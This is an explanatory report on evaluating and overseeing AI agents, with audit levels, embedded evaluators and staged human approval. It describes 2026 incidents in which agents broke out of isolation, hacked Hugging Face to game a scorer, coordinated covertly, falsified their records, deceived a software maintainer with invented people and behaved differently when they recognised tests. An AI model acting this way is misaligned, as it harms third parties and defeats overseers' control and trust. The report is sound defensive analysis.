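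The evaluator has to think of each rare condition and know how often it occurs. An attacker who can tamper with a sensor could make a rare condition occur daily. No number of trials will help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

Similarity also matters after the system is approved. If 50 stations use the same model, a situation it can't handle could stop all 50 at once. The average failure rate per station would be the same as with 50 different controllers, but neighbouring stations could no longer cover for a failed one.

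### The Epic sepsis model

An example from medicine shows why outside testing matters. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

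Researchers examined 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They measured how often Epic's model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't. Guessing would get 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert for 18% of stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The hospital's doctors had already noticed many of the cases, and the model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

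The timing of the predictions probably explains part of the gap. The researchers counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they added scores from the three hours afterwards, the result rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figure. By then, a doctor may already have ordered tests or treatment, so a warning is much less useful. A hospital could therefore learn little from Epic's figure about whether the model would help, even if the figure is accurate.

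Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Changing the alert threshold would not have improved the model's score of 0.63, because that score covers all thresholds. More extensive tuning might have improved it, but a hospital would then need to test the tuned version on its own patients, which is a reason to evaluate the system as deployed.

The sepsis model only advised doctors, who could ignore its alerts. If an agent had ordered antibiotics after every alert, it would have treated patients in about 6,100 hospital stays without sepsis and missed about 1,700 stays with it.

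### Four levels of assurance

The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model because their hospital ran it and had the patients' records. Outsiders rarely have as much access to a frontier AI company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of such a company can justify.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss |
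| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, and some internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous capability or glaring safety gap in this system | Capabilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the system's inner workings, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff interviews | The company followed its procedures in the areas sampled, and its test results hold up | Problems elsewhere, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
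| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and safety communications, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed major training runs, and has not hidden serious safety gaps | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

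AAL-1 might cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though these are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

Many people who worked on the proposal work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. That is a reason to be careful with their recommendations about how much auditing to buy, but it matters less for the table, which lists what each level can miss.

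AAL-1 seems too weak for a model that will control critical equipment, because the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust and may not confirm that customers receive the model that was tested. AAL-2 includes that check, but an audit of the developer at any level would not show whether the utility's agent handles a frozen sensor. The utility also needs an evaluation at the station, which can use the developer's audit as part of its evidence.

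### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. Both companies have since started doing so, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic went first, giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors.

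OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes further restrictions.

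| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and test results |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything it considers technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property |
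| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information freely, apart from what is off limits | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Publication | No veto, only narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

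OpenAI's programme does not yet provide the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such evaluations yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Four months is still a big improvement on the six days on site that outside investigators got after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Mother Jones is harsher about the programme, but the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

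Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what both companies promised. Of the four levels, it looks most like AAL-2 with some features of AAL-3, but it does not reach AAL-3, where the auditor can examine anything. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

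### Pay, conflicts and the power to publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. METR meets this standard fairly well. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that it accepts no payment for evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* page reports funding commitments of around $71 million over six months. METR still depends on developers for access, and a company that dislikes its reports could choose a different evaluator next time.

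Accenture has a more serious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, because Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude's success. It may do careful work, but a favourable report from it should carry less weight than one from METR.

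Companies in other industries commonly pay for their own evaluations, as in financial auditing. To limit the harm from this arrangement, Brundage and colleagues propose making auditors disclose financial ties, preventing companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the company under evaluation would have to pay.

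There is evidence that unpaid evaluators are willing to criticise developers. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. Later, a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which outsiders could hardly have found by querying a model.

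An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Evaluators also need employees who feel able to talk to them, since employees often know where the problems are. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make staff interviews less informative.

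At the pumping station, the utility can give an evaluator everything except what only the developer knows, such as when the model changes. The utility's contract with the developer should require notice of each change and a way to confirm which version is running. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without good reason. If the developer will not identify the version, the evaluator cannot confirm that the tested system is the one running the pumps, and should not approve it to act alone.

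## Why can a system pass its tests and still exceed its permissions?

Suppose the pumping station's agent never opens the relief valve it isn't permitted to open in any simulated run, and the utility then puts the agent in charge of the real station. The agent could still open the valve later, for at least four reasons. It may face a situation that nobody simulated. Opening the valve may become the only way to meet its target. It may have kept the valve shut in the tests only because it recognised the simulator. Another agent may also ask it to open the valve.

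Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence on all four. They happened during tests of hacking ability, so none involved a system that an evaluator had approved and a customer was using. But they are the best available record of what capable agents do on real networks when they can exceed their permissions.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. They entered Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data, and later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's security monitoring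 raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released publicly. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them, so their findings about the agents' motives are less certain than their counts.

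Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents a real internet connection, partly so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

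Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models.

AISI then tested OpenAI's models for similar behaviour in a full simulation. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in which a set-up mistake let its Claude models reach the open internet during hacking tests.

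| Case | Real or simulated | Safeguards switched off or missing | What follows for ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Real | Production instructions and harness, safety classifiers, automatic review of actions, monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Agents are able to do this, but probably do it far less often with the safeguards on |
| AISI's 122 runs | Simulated target, real internet | The developers' cyber classifiers; AISI also had no live monitoring built for the test | A model may deceive real people without instructions to do so, but two similar challenges cannot give a general rate |
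| Anthropic's four incidents | Real, although the instructions described a simulation | Cyber safeguards | An agent with a wrong description of its setting can do real damage |
| AISI's later test | Simulated | OpenAI's cyber classifiers | Astra was more prone to this behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but 29.2% is not a rate for customers |

### Conditions that the tests did not cover

A deployed agent may run for months, but evaluators usually have only days or weeks to test it. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use. Anthropic's main concern was long runs with network access, which are hard to reproduce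 in a day.

A good test result may also come from a different job than the one the system is later given. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. That is reassuring about coding assistants, but it is little evidence of how the same models would behave when given a hacking task they cannot solve.

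Two tests can rank the same models in opposite order. OpenAI presents Astra as less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. In OpenAI's honeypot, a test that tempts a model to misbehave, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for Astra. But in AISI's simulation, Astra misbehaved more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be because the honeypot used ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI had stepped up training against the kinds of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face incident. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

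The limits around an agent can also face conditions that nobody tested, including a newer model than the one they were tested with. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation around its agents, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

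### Goals pursued through forbidden means

Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's author did not intend, was the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

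The agents soon found a shortcut to the hidden codes. But they had read that the benchmark also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, so they started looking for ways to fool this check. Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes, without the intrusion.

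The agents had clear instructions to use only the intended flaw, and they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical objections rarely limited what agents did, and that no agent tried to alert a human.

These agents would probably have described their permissions correctly if asked, so it is more useful to test whether an agent obeys a rule when obeying it means failing the task. At the pumping station, the evaluator could simulate a burst main that drains the reservoir below 60% even with every pump at its permitted maximum. The agent should report that it can't meet the target and hand over to the engineer. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely or asking for clarification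 when a task is impossible.

In some of AISI's runs, the agent went outside its permitted scope after a mistake in the instructions led it to conclude that no solution existed within that scope. In others, it did so even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

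Some agents also falsified the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These cases were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning about tampering concerned fooling the automated scorer, not people. Still, an evaluator should use records that the agent cannot alter, such as the pump controller's log, to count violations.

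### Behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. If a model follows rules more carefully when it suspects a test, its violation rate in tests will be too low. Suppose it suspects a test in a share q of the runs, breaks a rule at rate a in those runs, and at rate b in the others:

measured rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

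Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of test runs, and exceeds its permissions in 0.1% of those runs and 2% of the others. The evaluator would measure an overall rate of 0.29%. In deployment, where the model has no reason to suspect a test, the rate would be 2%, about seven times as high.

Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. This training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness itself made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

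More recent results suggest that models can still recognise tests. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned being in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but that both could tell tests from real use when asked. A model that never mentions a test may therefore still recognise one. The news site Transformer reported that, in AISI's simulation, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated. OpenAI's system card for Astra also has a section on metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

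Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that takes a simulation for a game may break rules that it would follow if real people could be hurt. If Astra did this, the 29.2% overstates what it would do on a real network. But a model that can also mistake reality for a simulation might break those rules on a real network too. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was real. AISI can't yet say when Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed.

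An evaluator can reduce the difference by feeding the agent the station's real sensor records, including their gaps and oddities, instead of a tidy simulation. It also helps to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, although in some of the second group the model will suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Interaction among many agents

A test of one agent can miss behaviour that appears only when there are many. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a forbidden first step, such as leaving a message for other agents. If an evaluator tests 300 agents separately, there is a 97% chance that none of them will take that step. If a company then runs 30,000 agents at once (OpenAI had launched tens of thousands), there is a 95% chance that at least one will take that step.

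After the first step, the agents stopped acting independently. One agent asked for help with an impossible task on the main message board, and within hours more than 50 others had joined. They shared what they found and assigned each other work. Some risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group. During the main phase of the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part.

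Other agents could also overcome an agent's hesitation. One agent paused because it recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would cause harm outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although no human had authorised it. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents learned to work together on shared tasks. It is now training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

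Agents from different companies can influence each other. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. In AISI's 122 runs, one agent left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts and other material that later agents found and reused. The runs were not fully independent, which is another reason to be careful with AISI's rates.

A utility with agents at 50 stations should test several together and include a case in which one agent asks another to exceed its limits. It should also look for places where agents could leave each other messages, such as a shared maintenance log, even if nobody intended them to communicate there.

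### Missing enforcement or badly configured tests?

These incidents may mainly reflect badly configured tests. The evaluators had switched safeguards off, asked the agents to hack, and often given them tasks with no permitted solution. The programmer Simon Willison says AISI accidentally attacked other organisations while running an evaluation. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found no further incidents as severe as its four.

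OpenAI has the strongest evidence for this reading. After the incident, it measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production instructions and harness. It also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards.

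Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attacking agents. The real number might be lower, since most agents joined only after others had started. But a company that sells a model to thousands of customers would run many more agents than OpenAI did in this test.

On the other reading, the incidents show that permissions need enforcement outside the model. The agents often knowingly exceeded their permissions. OpenAI also found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The first message appeared in May, two months before the intrusion. This suggests that the tendency came partly from training and that the July tests gave the agents an opportunity to act on it. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes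 that, in independent tests described in the system card, Astra sometimes asked a human for permission, received no approval and continued anyway.

The two readings predict different results if evaluators change one condition at a time:

| Change | Result if bad configuration was the main cause | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give agents only solvable tasks | Violations almost disappear | In some AISI runs, the agent could have solved the task properly but still went outside its scope |
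| State the prohibition explicitly | Violations almost disappear | Astra attacked in some simulated runs despite an explicit ban on internet access |
| Add the production instructions without the production harness | Instructions alone prevent most violations | OpenAI reports only their combined effect |
| Count the attempts that safeguards block in ordinary use | Hardly any attempts | AISI sees no clear sign of such activity, but a blocked attempt may leave no trace outside the company |

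The third comparison matters most to a utility. If the instructions alone produced most of the hundredfold reduction, a utility could achieve much of that reduction with well-written instructions, but if the harness produced it, OpenAI's result would be evidence for enforcement outside the model. Evaluators would have to run these comparisons on ordinary work as well as hacking tasks, in settings that the model cannot easily recognise as tests.

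According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine the causes too, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would fix it. Wijk and colleagues could not examine this in their six days at OpenAI. On 23 October, AISI published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, having announced security changes to its evaluations earlier that month.

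Both readings are partly right. The incidents are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will exceed its permissions, and the true rate is probably much lower than in these tests. But a utility can't guarantee that every target will be achievable or that every instruction will describe the station correctly, and one forbidden command may burst a main. It should therefore enforce the most important limits outside the model. OpenAI's isolation was such a limit and it failed, so the utility also has to test each limit against an agent at least as capable as the one that limit is meant to restrain.

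## How can human approval be withdrawn in stages?

An organisation that does not yet trust an AI agent can have a person approve each action, then drop that requirement step by step as the agent proves reliable. The loss of safety depends on how many mistakes the person was catching, and recent experiments suggest that people often catch few.

### What approval catches

Programmers approve 97% of the actions for which Anthropic's coding agent requests permission. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a company-funded study that examined whether 1,053 professional testers would notice a bad request. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

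An automated check that uses an AI model to screen each command blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so adding a person would have raised the total to 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it was making the automated check the default, which lets customers run the agent for longer. The testers also worked in a practice environment, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could delete their own company's data. I would not rely on the exact figure of 13.6%, but the decline during a session fits the well-known pattern of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many similar requests.

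Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests even when it is wrong, can affect a person who is not tired. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

Some users respond to constant approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do (some cases involved both).

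### Does a person improve the decision?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, an AI system, and the two together on the same task. On average, the two together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone.

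The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. One of the experiments used an AI system that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. On the first, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI's advice 69%, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. On the second, identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average.

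These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's agents. AI models have improved a lot since then, so a human veto probably lowers accuracy on more tasks now. But the experiments mostly measured average performance, which gives no extra weight to stopping a rare, serious error, such as a command that would burst a water main.

Approval also gives an organisation somebody to hold responsible, which is only fair if that person had a realistic chance of noticing the mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish, an automation researcher, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where they didn't, and a human takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

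### Loss of skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, the person supervising it gets less practice and knows less about the current situation. This makes difficult cases harder to judge, and the supervisor approves more readily. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the start of this process as an irony of automation, because the operator of a reliable machine is least prepared when it finally fails.

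Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train new models on them, the models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and have not shown that it happens. Their evidence for the earlier steps is better, although much of it comes from other kinds of automation or from chatbot users, and some is self-reported.

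One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise partway through a long plan. Their argument seems right for a coding agent that works for an hour, but less so for an agent that makes the same simple decision every day.

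Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to protect overseers' abilities. A reviewer could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the task unaided. Managers could also regularly plant errors to test the reviewer. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to rate staff.

### When review helps

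Reviewers make better decisions when they can see what an action will lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

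They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
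| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them more reason to stay alert than a reviewer at work, who may see one unsafe request in a thousand.

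People also seem more engaged when they review a whole plan. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but even those show that users are reading the plans.

Letting users write rules in advance could also reduce the number of approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

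The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the people who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Fewer requests did not make these people more careful, so an organisation should not expect that cutting the number of requests will be enough to make people review the rest properly. Somebody who understands the risks has to decide which actions need no approval and which the system must never take.

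### Six stages

In May 2026, an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore produced a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The report accepts that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long sequences of them. It recommends that organisations require human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is, and relax approval only as an agent's performance justifies it. It also acknowledges that governance lags behind how companies already grant autonomy.

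Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose a similar scheme with four stages, from an agent that makes recommendations to one that acts within policy limits. They have not tested the scheme, but they illustrate it with an email agent. Neither proposal settles how much evidence each move between stages should require.

The six-stage scheme below is filled in for a hospital that wants an agent to order about 100 routine supplies a day. Unlike a scale of autonomy levels, it includes rules for moving up or down a stage.

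| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Permission gained | Event that sends the system back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Simulation | A written operating envelope and a realistic simulator | None outside the simulator | A forbidden order: redesign the system |
| 2. Shadow mode | The agent meets the evaluator's pass marks in simulation | Read live stock levels and prices | A serious error: fix it and restart the count |
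| 3. Advice | 3,000 shadow decisions without a serious error | Show recommendations to the buyers, who place the orders | Buyers do worse with the advice than without it |
| 4. Approval of each action | Better results with the advice; buyers catch most planted errors | Send an order once a buyer confirms it | An attempt to send an unapproved order, or buyers miss planted errors |
| 5. Bounded action with later review | Several months of checked orders; tested caps and cancellation | Send orders of up to £1,000 without approval | A serious error, an attempt to exceed a cap, or a new model version |
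| 6. Action without routine review | At least a year at stage 5 and a fresh independent evaluation | The same orders, with no daily check | Any event from stage 5, or the permission expires |

In shadow mode, the buyers should not see the agent's decisions. A specialist can then compare the agent's orders with the buyers' without knowing which are which. At 100 decisions a day, the hospital would have 3,000 in a month, but it would learn little from a summer month about how the agent handles winter flu.

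Another limitation of shadow mode is that the agent's decisions have no consequences. If it "orders" gloves on Monday, none arrive, so on Tuesday it will see that stocks are low and order them again. Staff can correct for this by updating the agent each day with what the buyers ordered, but then the hospital won't find out how the agent deals with the results of its own mistakes.

Once the buyers see the agent's advice, their choices are no longer an independent standard, because they may follow it. For one order in ten, the hospital can ask them to write down their own choice before seeing the advice. It can then compare the buyers alone, the agent alone and the two together, as in the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues. If the agent does better alone than with the buyers, the hospital has a reason to move quickly through stage 4, as long as other limits are in place.

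At stage 4, the evidence should come from checking what the hospital received against what it needed, rather than from counting approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. The count could also hide serious errors. If the agent gets 1% of orders badly wrong and the buyers catch 13.6% of those, 1,000 orders will contain about ten serious errors, yet there is a 26% chance that the buyers reject none of them. Because approval may stop few errors, the spending caps should also start at this stage.

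At stage 5, people check orders after the agent has sent them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists such auditing as one of three ways to oversee an agent, along with real-time monitoring and steering. If staff check a random 20 of the 100 daily orders and the agent makes one serious error a day, they will take five days on average to find the first one, even if they recognise every error they see. The hospital could shorten the delay by also checking all unusual orders. It could also hold each day's orders until the evening, so that staff can still cancel them.

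The move to stage 6 is the hardest to justify. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people increase with the control they hand over. The paper is most concerned about systems with no human constraints, which are far from a purchasing agent with a spending cap, but its argument still applies to slow problems that never trigger an alarm, such as an agent that drifts towards more expensive suppliers. The hospital would also gain little from stage 6, saving 40 minutes of staff time a day if checking an order takes two minutes. For most uses like this one, it seems better to stay at stage 5.

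### Moving back down

A named person should decide whether to give an agent more autonomy. Reductions should happen automatically, because managers who have come to depend on the agent will be inclined to explain away its failures. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval if an automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

The weakness of this rule is that it replaces the automated check with people, who caught far fewer dangerous commands in Anthropic's own study. Users may pay more attention after several blocks, but the study did not test that. If the purchasing agent tries to get around a cap, the hospital should return it to shadow mode, where it cannot send anything. Going back one stage is enough for an ordinary mistake, such as ordering the wrong size of syringe.

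Demotion also requires people who can take over. If the buyers haven't placed an order for a year, they may no longer know which supplier delivers at short notice. The hospital could have them do all the ordering one day in ten, without the agent's help. Airlines similarly encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally.

### Why a cap on each action is not enough

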